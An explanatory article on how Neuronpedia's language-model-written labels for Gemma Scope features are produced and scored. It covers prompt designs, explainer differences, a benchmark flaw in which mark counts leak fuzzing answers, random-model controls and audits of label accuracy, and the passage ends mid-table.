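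But the slider can also filter out the right feature. When Lin searched for a feature that responds to any word beginning with Z, he had to raise the limit because he expected such a general feature to fire more often than one for "zebra". People searching for broad concepts, such as a language or a writing style, may have to do the same and get noisier results.

### One subject, two lists

The two searches treat a request for "density" differently. A label search in Gemma 2 2B has at least three strong candidates. Feature 6548 has "density" itself as one of its labels. Neuronpedia labels feature 6491 at layer 2 "references to density in a scientific context" and feature 14386 at layer 13 "terms related to density and its measurements within various contexts". The labels give little reason to choose one feature over another, and the differences in wording may come more from the labelling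 model than from Gemma.

The visitor could instead run the sentence "The density of ice is lower than that of water" through layer 16. With 78 features firing on each of about 10 tokens, the search would have nearly 800 firings to rank. Feature 6548 probably accounts for one or two of them. The rest would come from features that respond to other aspects of the sentence, such as ice, water, the comparison and the grammar. Selecting only the token "density" would cut the list to around 78 features. Feature 6548 should be among them, but it may not come first.

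Lin's example for the newer search was a text about the Magna Carta. The top feature fired on 14 tokens, and its label was about "historical references", which is a sensible description of the text as a whole. It came first because this search runs the text and ranks features higher if they fire throughout it. A label search for "Magna Carta" would probably not have put this feature first, because it matches the query against the words in each label, and any label about charters or medieval law would be closer.

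To find a feature for a particular concept, it helps to run two texts that differ only in that concept. If the second text is "The colour of ice is lighter than that of water", features for ice, water and comparison should appear in both lists. Features that fire only on the first text are better candidates for density, though some will respond only to the word's spelling.

### Checking beyond the examples

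However you find a feature, its page shows mostly its strongest firings, which are a small sample of the total. The data Lin released in 2025 averaged roughly 50 stored activations for each feature then on the site. Feature 6548 fired on about 18,000 tokens, so if it has a typical number of stored examples, nearly all its firings are missing from its page.

The missing examples may also differ in kind from the top ones. The encoder's score is a weighted sum, so a very high score usually needs a close match with the encoder's direction for that feature. A low score can come from a partial match, or from another concept whose direction happens to overlap. JumpReLU's threshold removes the weakest of these, but the rest still count as firings. The top examples for a density feature might all be about physics, while the weaker ones include crowded cities, thick fog or people called Denny. To address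 this gap, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes guidelines for writing labels that remain valid over a wider range of contexts.

The test box lets a reader look for such cases directly. For feature 6548, a few short texts would cover a lot:

- "The density of lead is high" should make it fire. If it doesn't, the label is wrong or too broad.
- "Lead is heavy for its size" has the idea without the word. Silence here would suggest that the feature follows the word.
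- "He can be a bit dense" has a related word with another meaning.
- "Denny bought two packs" uses words that the feature promotes. A firing would mean that it also responds to them as input, which the list of promoted tokens can't establish.

How strongly a feature fires matters, as well as whether it fires. An activation of 2 on the last sentence means little if the first gives 60, but it matters a good deal to anyone who counts every non-zero value as a detection. The results are worth writing down, because Neuronpedia saves searches, which people can share by link, but not one-off tests.

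Examples help even less with finding texts on which a feature should fire but doesn't, because those texts never appear on the page. The "starts with S" feature in Gemma Scope could therefore look accurate even though it didn't fire on "short". Lin used the API to check for such failures in his Z feature, which came from a Matryoshka dictionary that David Chanin had trained for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. He tested 427 English Scrabble words that begin with Z, and the feature fired on all of them.

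That is much stronger evidence than a page of examples, although Lin added that it didn't mean absorption was solved. A feature that fired on every English word would also have passed the word-list test, so a full check would need words that begin with other letters too.

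## How does a language model write the labels?

Researchers use the term "explainer" for the language model that writes a label. It is separate from Gemma, and for most of Gemma Scope it was a small, cheap commercial model. The explainer can't run Gemma or try the feature on new text, so the label is a guess based only on the prompt.

### From text to label

1. Software runs text through Gemma and stores each feature's top-activating examples.
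2. It cuts a snippet from each example, around the token where the feature fired most strongly.
3. It indicates where the feature fired, either by listing every token with its activation or by marking tokens in the running text.
4. It adds instructions and sends everything to the explainer.
5. It saves the reply as the label, with the names of the prompt and the explainer.

The first step takes between half an hour and a few hours per dictionary, according to the instructions Neuronpedia publishes with its code.

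The list format in step 3 gives the explainer one token per line, followed by a tab and a number. The phrase "over the moon" takes up at least three lines, and a surname like Epperson takes up two, "Epp" and "erson". The research group EleutherAI uses the other format, which keeps the sentence whole and puts marks around the firing tokens, as in "he was <<over the moon>> to find". *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* reports that a more natural format gave significantly better explanations of neurons with much less computation.

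### The prompts behind the Gemma labels

The list format dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. According to Bau Lab's summary, *Automated Interpretability*, they ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and, for each neuron, gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated it most strongly. They had found that such texts led to better explanations than random ones.

Neuronpedia used this prompt for its first Gemma 2 labels. Lin had only added newer models and context windows, according to *oai_token-act-pair*, Neuronpedia's page for this "explanation type" (the site's term for a prompt design). gpt-4o-mini wrote the labels, and the note "Triggered by @bot" beside them suggests the job was automatic. A typical label, for feature 12132 at layer 2 of the 9B model, was "phrases related to activation events or processes".

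For the attention dictionaries, Neuronpedia used a different OpenAI prompt, designed for attention heads. Its labels have the form "attends to X from Y", such as "attends to the header tokens from body-related tokens" for feature 395 at layer 0 of the 2B model. The labels take this form because of the prompt, whatever the feature does. For example, Neuronpedia has an *oai_attention-head* label, "attends to financial or ratings-related organizations", for a residual-stream feature from the original Gemma 2B, although residual-stream features don't attend to anything. With the ordinary prompt, the same explainer had described this feature as terms related to credit ratings.

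Neuronpedia changed its prompts in 2025, starting in May according to its *np_token-act-pair-logits*. The new prompt also included the tokens that the feature promotes, and it instructed the explainer to be more concise and leave out openings like "phrases related to". Another version, *np_max-act-logits*, imitates Anthropic's method for labelling features in its circuit-tracing work. It replaces the long lists of tokens and values with 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token and the top 10 promoted tokens. Its labels are often a single word, such as "bleed" or "adjust".

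Most of the newer Gemma labels come from Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* prompt. It contains the same information but fewer instructions and examples, because Neuronpedia expected newer explainers to need less direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used it to relabel Gemma 2 features, and Flash-Lite also used it to label Gemma 3 features. A Gemma 2 page can therefore have three labels from two prompts and three explainers.

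Flash-Lite sometimes returned its reasoning along with its answer, and Neuronpedia stored all of it as the label. These labels show what the prompt contained. Flash-Lite gets four lists: the peak tokens, the tokens that follow them, the promoted tokens and the snippets. It must answer in 3 to 20 words, look for a pattern instead of listing tokens, and avoid phrases such as "This neuron detects". The stored label for feature 262094 in a layer 5 transcoder for the Gemma 3 27B chat model is hundreds of words of reasoning that stop before any answer.

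### One label, worked through

Another of these accidents on Neuronpedia does reach an answer, so it is possible to follow the explainer from the four lists to the label:

- **Peak tokens:** "who" three times, "they", "They", "which", "that", "to", and fragments such as "s" and "9".
- **Next tokens:** "could", "move", "calls", "take", "prefer", "blocked" and others.
- **Promoted tokens:** "think", "thinks", "believe", "believes", "prefer" and "oblivious", along with two names from computer code.
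- **Snippets:** these include a complaint about "homeowners who take bathroom pictures with the toilet seat up", a remark that "They blocked more nominees", and a claim that America "seems to prefer segregation".

The explainer's output described the peak tokens as often introducing a clause, and set aside "s" and "9" as possible noise. It gave most weight to the promoted tokens, as strong evidence of belief and opinion. It then rechecked the snippets and identified a judgement in nearly all of them, including an implicit one about the toilet seat. The final label was "societal beliefs and judgments".

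"Words just before a verb about what people think or do" fits the same evidence at least as well. Nearly all the recognisable peak tokens come right before a verb, and most of the promoted tokens are verbs of thinking. The snippets contain opinions, but so does a lot of text on the internet. The two labels imply different results for "That verdict was a disgrace", which is a judgement with no such word, and for "the engineers who think the bridge is safe", where "who" comes before "think" but nobody is judging society. A person could try both sentences in the test box in a minute, but the explainer had no way to do that.

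### How the choices shape a label

Before a language model can be prompted for labels, someone has to choose the text that the examples come from. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports testing a 131k dictionary for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text. About 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. On text from the Pile, which is closer to what Google DeepMind trained on, these shares fell to 15% and 1%. A feature that never fires in the sample can't get a label from its examples, and a rare one gets a label based on the few examples found. Neuronpedia's sample for Gemma 2 2B is about half the size of the 10-million-token sample used in that test.

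The next choice is which firings to show. EleutherAI compared labels written from 10, 20 or 40 examples, taken either from the strongest firings or from the whole range, on dictionaries for GPT-2 and Llama. Labels based only on the strongest firings were too narrow and missed the weaker firings. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding, since EleutherAI drew its weaker examples from text on which the feature fired. However, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* warns that sampling evenly across the range can produce labels so broad that they mean little.

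Neuronpedia's prompts use the text where a feature fires most strongly. The lists in the leaked working have only 10 or 12 entries, and some of those are near-duplicates. The 10 peak tokens for feature 262094 include "locked" four times, from repeats of one phrase, and "time" twice, from a computer log. The explainer therefore had only six distinct examples, which may be why it didn't find a pattern.

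A 24-token snippet is about 18 words, which is enough to show an idiom but probably not enough to show that every snippet comes from a letter of complaint. EleutherAI's later pipeline used 32 tokens, and its developers expected it to do badly on features that depend on longer passages. Longer snippets would have meant fewer examples or a more expensive explainer.

Including a feature's promoted tokens in the prompt can change its label completely. On Neuronpedia, gpt-4o-mini first labelled feature 468 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B "terms related to scientific and technical processes", without being given the promoted tokens. The feature's top promoted token is ")", at 1.33, well ahead of the next. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the promoted tokens, wrote "followed by a closing parenthesis". The newer label is much easier to test, and the older one may just reflect how often scientific writing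 uses brackets. However, the two labels came from different models as well as different prompts, and Flash-Lite, given the newer prompt, wrote only "words followed by punctuation".

In EleutherAI's experiments, however, labels didn't score significantly better when the explainer saw promoted tokens or reasoned step by step, and they tended to become vague. But the scores measured how well a label predicts where a feature fires, so a label that correctly described the feature's effect on output would get little credit. In the same post, EleutherAI describes a feature of Pythia, another open model, that fires on assorted function words and punctuation. The explainer couldn't find a pattern in these until it saw that the feature promotes "her", "she" and "herself". Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*,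 basing descriptions on a feature's effect on output.

Because the prompt asks for one short phrase, a label may leave out some of the tokens that activate a feature. In one leaked case on Neuronpedia, six of the ten peak tokens are forms of "menu" and the other four are "ár" (twice), "TAR" and "et". The stored label ends in "menu and served" and doesn't reflect the other four. They could be noise, or the feature could respond to two different things, but a phrase that covers both would be clumsy and the prompt discourages lists. Explainers sometimes give a list anyway. One label for a Gemma 3 feature is "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira", where "words starting with Shak" would have been more useful. The May 2025 prompt did allow for uncertainty. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled one Gemma 2 transcoder feature "unclear" and another "seemingly random tokens in running text".

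Finally, different models write different labels even with the same prompt. For feature 3553 in a dictionary for the original Gemma 2B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both wrote labels about place names, while gpt-4o-mini wrote one about economic agreements or negotiations. For feature 1 at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia displays a snippet about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the feature "con" and GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech", both of which are reasonable descriptions of the snippet. EleutherAI found that stronger models generally write better labels, so using gpt-4o-mini for millions of Gemma 2 features probably made their labels somewhat less accurate.

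### Why the labels are cheap

There was little alternative to using a language model to write the labels. A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in the main Gemma Scope set would need about 250 years of full-time work. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that automatically interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

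Most of that saving comes from scoring the labels more cheaply. EleutherAI also gave prices per million features:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $160 | $3,400 |
| Scoring by detection or fuzzing (newer methods) | $125 | $2,540 |
| Scoring by simulation (OpenAI's method) | $4,700 | $96,000 |

At these rates, labels for 30 million features would cost about $4,800 with GPT-4o mini and $102,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude cost is about 40% of what Lin had asked for to run all of Neuronpedia for a year. Neuronpedia's actual bill may have been higher than $4,800, because listing every token with its value makes the prompt longer. Scoring the labels would have added to the bill, but all three labels for feature 468 are marked "No Scores".

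### Labels without examples

Some methods use the feature's direction instead of text snippets. Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) had the model explain its own features. They asked it for the meaning of a placeholder word and inserted the feature's direction into the residual stream at that word's position. The model then continued the text as if the direction were the word's meaning. This method needs no separate explainer, but the answer can depend on how strongly the researchers insert the direction.

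Natural language autoencoders, which Neuronpedia added in May 2026, use models trained for the job. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study, one of them cut short. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a text $t$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

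$$\|\mathbf{x} - R(t)\|_2^2$$

which is the same reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder minimises. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, ordinary English replaces the learned dictionary, so nobody has to label anything afterwards.

That formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the verbalizer could in principle write gibberish that the reconstructor had learned to decode. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries. The reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance after the first stage and 60–80% by the end. The descriptions can still contain false details. For example, the verbalizer may name a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions.

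The descriptions do contain real information, though. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on the open model Qwen3-8B, partly with essays in English by native speakers of nine languages. The researchers asked Qwen, in 32 wordings, to identify attributes such as the writer's native language. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

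That test used whole activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) instead gave the verbalizer a single feature's direction and got "passable explanations for some SAE features". Some matched the top-activating examples, and some also resembled the existing labels. The method is cheaper than using a frontier model as the explainer, and it avoids arbitrary decisions about what to put in the prompt. But Lin and Chanin don't know why it sometimes works, and advise taking it with a "massive block of salt".

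One likely difficulty is that the verbalizer learned from complete activations, which combine many features, and a single direction may look unlike any of those activations. Lin and Chanin also ran the reverse test, putting existing labels through the reconstructor and comparing the output with each feature's direction. The match was almost always very poor, which fits this explanation. They suspect they first need to move the vector closer to the model's normal activations.

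None of this was available for Gemma 2 at launch. Neuronpedia's first two natural language autoencoders covered one layer of the Gemma 3 27B chat model and one layer of Llama 3.3 70B.

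## Does a high score mean that a label is right?

A label's score measures how well a language model, called the scorer, can predict from the label where the feature fires. The scorer doesn't see the feature's real activations. A wrong label should lead it to wrong predictions, so a high score is some evidence that the label is right. But a scorer can do well because the test is easy, and a label can be accurate about a feature that reflects nothing Gemma learned.

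Few Gemma Scope labels on Neuronpedia seem to have a score. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) checked features 0 to 1,199 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B for stored results of fuzzing, a common test, and found them for 12 features. A search of 3,000 more Gemma Scope features and 21 other dictionaries found one more fuzzing run. Most evidence about scores therefore comes from research samples, and researchers mainly use the average scores to compare dictionaries or labelling methods.

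### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the oldest of the three main scores and comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 neurons. The scorer reads the label and some snippets of text, and predicts an activation for every token. If $a_t$ is the true activation at token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction, the score is the Pearson correlation between them over all the tokens in all the snippets:

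$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars show averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the true values, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to them. Scale doesn't affect the score, so a scorer can predict 4 where the true value is 40 and 2 where it is 20 without lowering it.

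EleutherAI objected that simulation scores broad labels too highly. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, but the label just names the word. The scorer can predict that the feature fires on every "stop" and still get a high correlation. Simulation also takes a lot of compute, so the group introduced two yes-or-no tests that take less. In detection, the scorer reads whole snippets and picks out those in which the feature fires somewhere. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the label. In at least half of the snippets, the feature fires and the marks are on the tokens where it does. In the rest, the feature doesn't fire and a program has placed the marks.

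Both tests can use balanced accuracy as the score. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, the site's description of its fuzzing score, gives the formula as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of firing snippets, $TP$ is how many of them the scorer accepts, $N$ is the number of silent snippets, and $TN$ is how many of those it rejects. A made-up test of the label "density" could look like this:

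| Snippet | Does the feature fire on the marked token? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| the <<density>> of lead | yes | yes |
| population <<density>> rose | yes | yes |
| <<densely>> wooded hills | yes | yes |
| lost in thick <<fog>> | yes | no |
| she paid the <<bill>> | no | no |
| a <<heavy>> suitcase | no | yes |

The scorer accepts three of the four firing snippets and rejects one of the two silent ones, so the score is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. Rejecting the "fog" snippet suggests that the label is too narrow. Accepting the "heavy" snippet suggests that the label is too broad, or that the scorer applied it too loosely. The score would be the same if the error rates for firing and silent snippets were swapped.

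Averaging the two rates prevents a scorer from doing well by always giving the same answer. The GPT-2 runs that Chen studied on Neuronpedia each have 20 firing snippets and 5 silent ones, so a scorer that always answered yes would be right 80% of the time but score only 0.5. With only 5 silent snippets, each score is rather coarse, because a single wrong yes lowers it by 0.1. Neuronpedia's own description specifies 100 snippets of each kind.

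Balanced accuracy can also overstate how well a label would do on ordinary text, where a feature is silent (doesn't fire) on nearly all tokens. Feature 6548, the density feature from the earlier section, fires on 0.384% of tokens. Suppose a scorer using its label were right about 90% of firing tokens and 90% of silent ones, for a score of 0.9. In 100,000 tokens, it would find about 346 of the 384 firings and wrongly flag about 9,960 other tokens, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. If it were right about 97% of silent tokens instead, still only about 10% of its flags would be correct.

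The silent snippets are usually easy, too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that a random snippet is unlikely to contain the word on which a feature fires. If a feature fired on "bank" only when it meant a riverbank, the label "the word bank" could still get an excellent score, because the test would rarely include a snippet about a bank that lends money. Harder tests could take their silent snippets from similar features. Earlier work had found that many labels didn't distinguish a feature from closely related ones.

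### What do Gemma 2 labels score?

The same paper has the most useful scores for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and also acted as the scorer. These are the medians:

| What the label describes | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Features from a 131k dictionary | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Features from a 16k dictionary | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
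| Features of a random, untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Any feature, with a label chosen at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A typical Gemma Scope label therefore scores about halfway between guessing and perfection, but scores vary widely. A quarter of the fuzzing scores for the 131k dictionary were below 0.67 and a quarter were above 0.86. Labels written by people for a smaller sample of 100 features had a median fuzzing score of 0.75, no better than the machine-written labels. Much of the shortfall may thus come from features that are hard to describe in a phrase, or from the scorer.

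The researchers also compared the scores with human ratings. People rated how well 81 labels fitted about 700 text snippets, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a full description of the firing tokens. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. People therefore usually give good ratings to labels with high fuzzing scores, but there are many exceptions.

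Some of the exceptions are easy to find because their scores differ widely between tests. Feature 2 at layer 8 of the 131k dictionary has a label that begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The fuzzing scorer could recognise a marked phrase such as "is needed" as a fit. In detection, the scorer had to identify which sentences made the feature fire without any marks, and a great many sentences contain such verbs. Feature 281 has a label about web addresses with query parameters, and scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish links from other text, while the simulation scorer had to identify which parts of a link made the feature fire. I think the label describes the right kind of text but is nearly useless for identifying the tokens.

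A feature with a low score can also be meaningful. Feature 157 at layer 32 makes the model write words about reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6 because the texts it fires on have no simple description. Among layer 32 features, those with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to describe by their effect on the model's output.

The evidence behind Gemma Scope's design is older and concerns the features more than their labels. Lieberum and colleagues relied on a comparison of JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which included two interpretability studies. In the first, five people rated 405 features, five from each of 81 autoencoders. They saw examples from the full range of each feature's activations, without knowing which design it came from, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature mostly stood for one thing. The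 three designs came out about equal. The raters wrote their own explanations, so the study didn't test machine-written labels.

In the other study, Gemini Flash wrote labels for 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders, then used the labels to predict the features' activations. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations differed only a little between designs, while features of the same design varied widely. But Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the labels. A label that only listed the words in its examples, like the "Shakiness, Shakuntala" label in the previous section, could score well on such a test without capturing any general pattern. This matters less for comparing the three designs, since all had the same advantage. A random JumpReLU autoencoder scored much lower, though its average was still clearly above zero.

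### Counting marks instead of reading labels

Chen asked how well a simple rule could do on these tests if it ignored the label completely. On Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, the answer was better than the language models. The reason lies in how the scoring code places the marks:

1. In a firing snippet, it marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in that snippet.
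2. It then counts all the tokens with any activation in the firing snippets, including weak ones, and rounds the average per snippet up to a whole number, $n$.
3. In every silent snippet, it marks $n$ tokens.

Suppose a feature fires in three snippets, with activations of 10 and 2 in the first, 8, 1 and 1 in the second, and 9 and 2 in the third. Each of these snippets gets one mark, because only its strongest token passes the 0.3 cutoff. But the average number of active tokens is 7/3, so $n$ is 3 and every snippet where the feature doesn't fire gets three marks. Anyone who knows this can get every answer right without reading the label, by answering yes to snippets with one mark and no to snippets with three.

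According to Neuronpedia's description, silent snippets have marks in the same proportion as firing ones. Chen found that they had about twice as many, with an average of 3.6 against 1.9 in the GPT-2 runs and 19.9 against 9.2 in the Gemma runs. The counting rule answers yes whenever the number of marks differs from $n$:

| Stored fuzzing runs | Counting rule, told $n$ | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|
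| GPT-2 Small, 500 features, 1,001 runs | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features, 27 runs | 0.981 | 0.794 |

On Gemma, the rule beat the scorer in 24 of the 27 runs and lost in two. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them. As a check, Chen ran a fixed version of the scoring code on all 2,030 stored runs in the study. It produced the same marks on every item and the same order of items as in the stored data. The exact version Neuronpedia used to make the runs is still unknown.

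A more serious reservation is that the rule needs $n$, which the code computes from the true activations, and a scorer never sees those. A scorer could guess $n$ from the marks, for example by assuming that it equals the largest number of marks in a run. That is correct for 875 of the 1,001 GPT-2 runs, and a rule based on this guess scored 0.905. Chen then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on 500 new GPT-2 features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On Gemma, it scored 0.837 against 0.794, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.134 to 0.171. There were too few Gemma runs to tell whether a rule that has to guess $n$ beats the language models there.

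The GPT-2 runs have another leak that the Gemma runs don't. Their snippets are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the firing ones the strongest activation is on the ninth token. Silent snippets are almost never marked there, so a rule that accepts any snippet marked on the ninth token scores 0.979. The Gemma runs use 127-token passages in which the peak can be anywhere, and the same rule scores only 0.552 on them.

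Other tests have similar problems. EleutherAI's current software marks every silent snippet at the same position, and a rule that uses only this position scored 0.978 on items Chen built with a copy of the software's method. In OpenAI's simulation data, the five strongest snippets for each neuron come first. Predicting a firing on every token of those five gave a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations, made without access to the order, gave 0.160. SAEBench avoids the marking problem because it uses detection, which has no marks.

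### Did the scorers use the leak?

The scorers may not have used the leak in the test items. A scorer that counted marks would tend to reject firing snippets that happen to have $n$ marks, but Chen found that neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Llama 3.1 70B did so. Gemini was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a firing snippet if its central token had no mark. It may have used the marks' position, or such snippets may be harder to judge. For Llama, the difference was under four points and could have been chance.

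Chen also removed the leak by giving the silent snippets the same patterns of marks as the firing ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, about what guessing would give. Llama's score on the 500 GPT-2 features changed by −0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Chen could not retest the other original scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, because Google had retired it. A substitute, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the leak, though a quarter of its replies were unusable.

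The random labels in the earlier table are further evidence that scorers use the labels they are given. A scorer that only counted marks would have done about as well with a random label as with the real one, but the median score with random labels was 0.51.

Chen's results also don't overturn the published rankings, at least for now. The published fuzzing score for Gemma 2 9B's 131k dictionary was 0.03 higher than for the 16k one. The counting rule scores 0.028 lower on the 131k dictionary, so a scorer that used the leak would have narrowed the gap. Removing the leak changed the gap between Llama's scores for the two dictionaries by only 0.004. However, even with the original marks, Llama's score was slightly higher for the 16k dictionary, the reverse of the published order, though the difference could be chance.

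A separate test on 49 GPT-2 features didn't show that position cues change which features rank highest in simulation. This is weak reassurance, because it is unknown whether the test can detect a real change in ranking. When Chen deliberately planted a position cue, the ranking hardly changed and the test never gave a positive result.

Chen recommends publishing each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label. A scorer should beat that rule with the real label but not with a shuffled one. Scorers can do this on cleaner items. For the same 49 features, Chen cut snippets from web text so that the peak could fall anywhere, and tried simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real labels clearly contained information about the features, even though 0.331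 is much lower than 0.838.

### Random models and random features

Even a label that passes a clean test may describe a feature that has little to do with what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder and used fuzzing to score the labels. In the larger models, the trained and random versions had very similar scores. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

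The control suggests why random models do so well. A random model still gives the word "whale" the same starting vector each time, and its layers preserve enough of the difference between words for an autoencoder to find a "whale" feature. A label for that feature can be correct without the model having learned anything, because the label describes a regularity that was already in the text.

Features in trained models did differ from those in random models, although the label scores didn't show it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract things. In the random models, features mostly continued to activate on only one or a few tokens. The researchers, who didn't test Gemma, therefore claim only that average label scores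 can't show whether autoencoders find anything extra in trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left Gemma 2 2B unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. They trained their own dictionaries of 73,728 features at layer 12 rather than using Gemma Scope's, and had GPT-4o mini label 200 features from each. The score was detection accuracy on 50 snippets where the feature fired and 50 where it didn't. Ordinary autoencoders averaged 0.90. A variant in which each decoder direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8) averaged 0.88.

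That is less damning than it sounds, because the encoder in this variant could still learn when each feature should fire, and a label only has to predict firing. A variant with a random, frozen encoder is a stricter test of whether learning matters, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The fully random autoencoder in the earlier table did worse still, with a median detection score of 0.54. Label scores can therefore distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, but they are a poor test of whether the decoder directions, which steering uses, are right.

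A more direct check is to change features and see how the model's output changes. Korznikov and colleagues used a benchmark that measures whether this can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The variant with nearly random decoder directions scored 0.73, and the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72. They call their results a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". In a simulation with 3,200 known features, though, they found that a JumpReLU autoencoder could explain 71% of the variance while recovering fewer than a tenth of the features, and that nearly all the features it recovered were among the most frequent.

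## How often are the labels wrong, and how do they mislead?

A label can fail in three ways. The feature may have no single meaning, so no short phrase fits it. The feature may have a clear meaning but the wrong label. Or the label may be true but too broad to predict which texts activate the feature or to distinguish it from neighbouring features. A better explainer can correct a wrong label and often a broad one, but it can't help much when the feature has no single meaning.

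### Two hundred random features

The most direct count of wrong labels comes from Gemma 3. Meng, Guo and colleagues (*SAEVerbalizer*, 2026) wanted to train a model on Neuronpedia's labels, so they first checked the labels' quality by hand. They drew 200 random features from one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, the medium-sparsity one with 262k features at layer 31 of the Gemma 3 27B chat model, and judged each label after reading the feature's top-activating examples.

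| What they found | Features | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 155 | 77.5% |
| A coherent pattern, but an inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |
| A coherent pattern and an accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |

Of the 45 features with a pattern, 51% had accurate labels. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 65% (by Wilson's method). The interval for the share of features without a pattern is narrower, from 71% to 83%. Both intervals account only for sampling error, and another team might also draw the line between coherent and incoherent features differently.

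A feature whose examples show no pattern may still have a specific effect on the model's output. A feature in EleutherAI's Pythia that promotes "her" and "she" looked like noise until the explainer was given its promoted tokens, and some of the 155 could be like it. The labels on the 155 would mislead either way, because a phrase that sums up unrelated snippets doesn't describe anything.

These percentages don't carry over to Gemma 2. The examples on Gemma 2 pages come from the Pile instead of chat transcripts, and many of the labels come from other explainers and prompts. Gemma Scope 2's Matryoshka training also favours low-numbered features, an ordering that Gemma 2's dictionaries lack. Meng and colleagues noticed that good labels were more common among low-numbered features, but a random draw mostly misses them because only one feature in 16 of a 262k dictionary has a number below 16,384.

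Layer 31 may also have been an unlucky choice. The team later had another language model filter the labels at four layers. The sizes of the resulting training and test sets imply that at least 50,000 labels passed at layer 16 (19% of the dictionary), but at most about 26,000 passed at layer 31 (10%), the fewest of the four. Layer 31 is halfway through the model, and the halfway layer also had the fewest passing labels in the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3.

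### A rougher figure for Gemma 2

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, tested how well labels for Gemma 2 features predict what makes those features fire. For each label, a language model wrote ten new sentences that should make the feature fire strongly. A sentence counted as a hit if the feature reached at least half of the highest activation stored on Neuronpedia. In an easier test, the language model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passed if the fitting sentences had the higher average activation. The researchers used 300 features from each layer.

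| Gemma Scope dictionary | Hits, default label | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 label | Default labels that pass the easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
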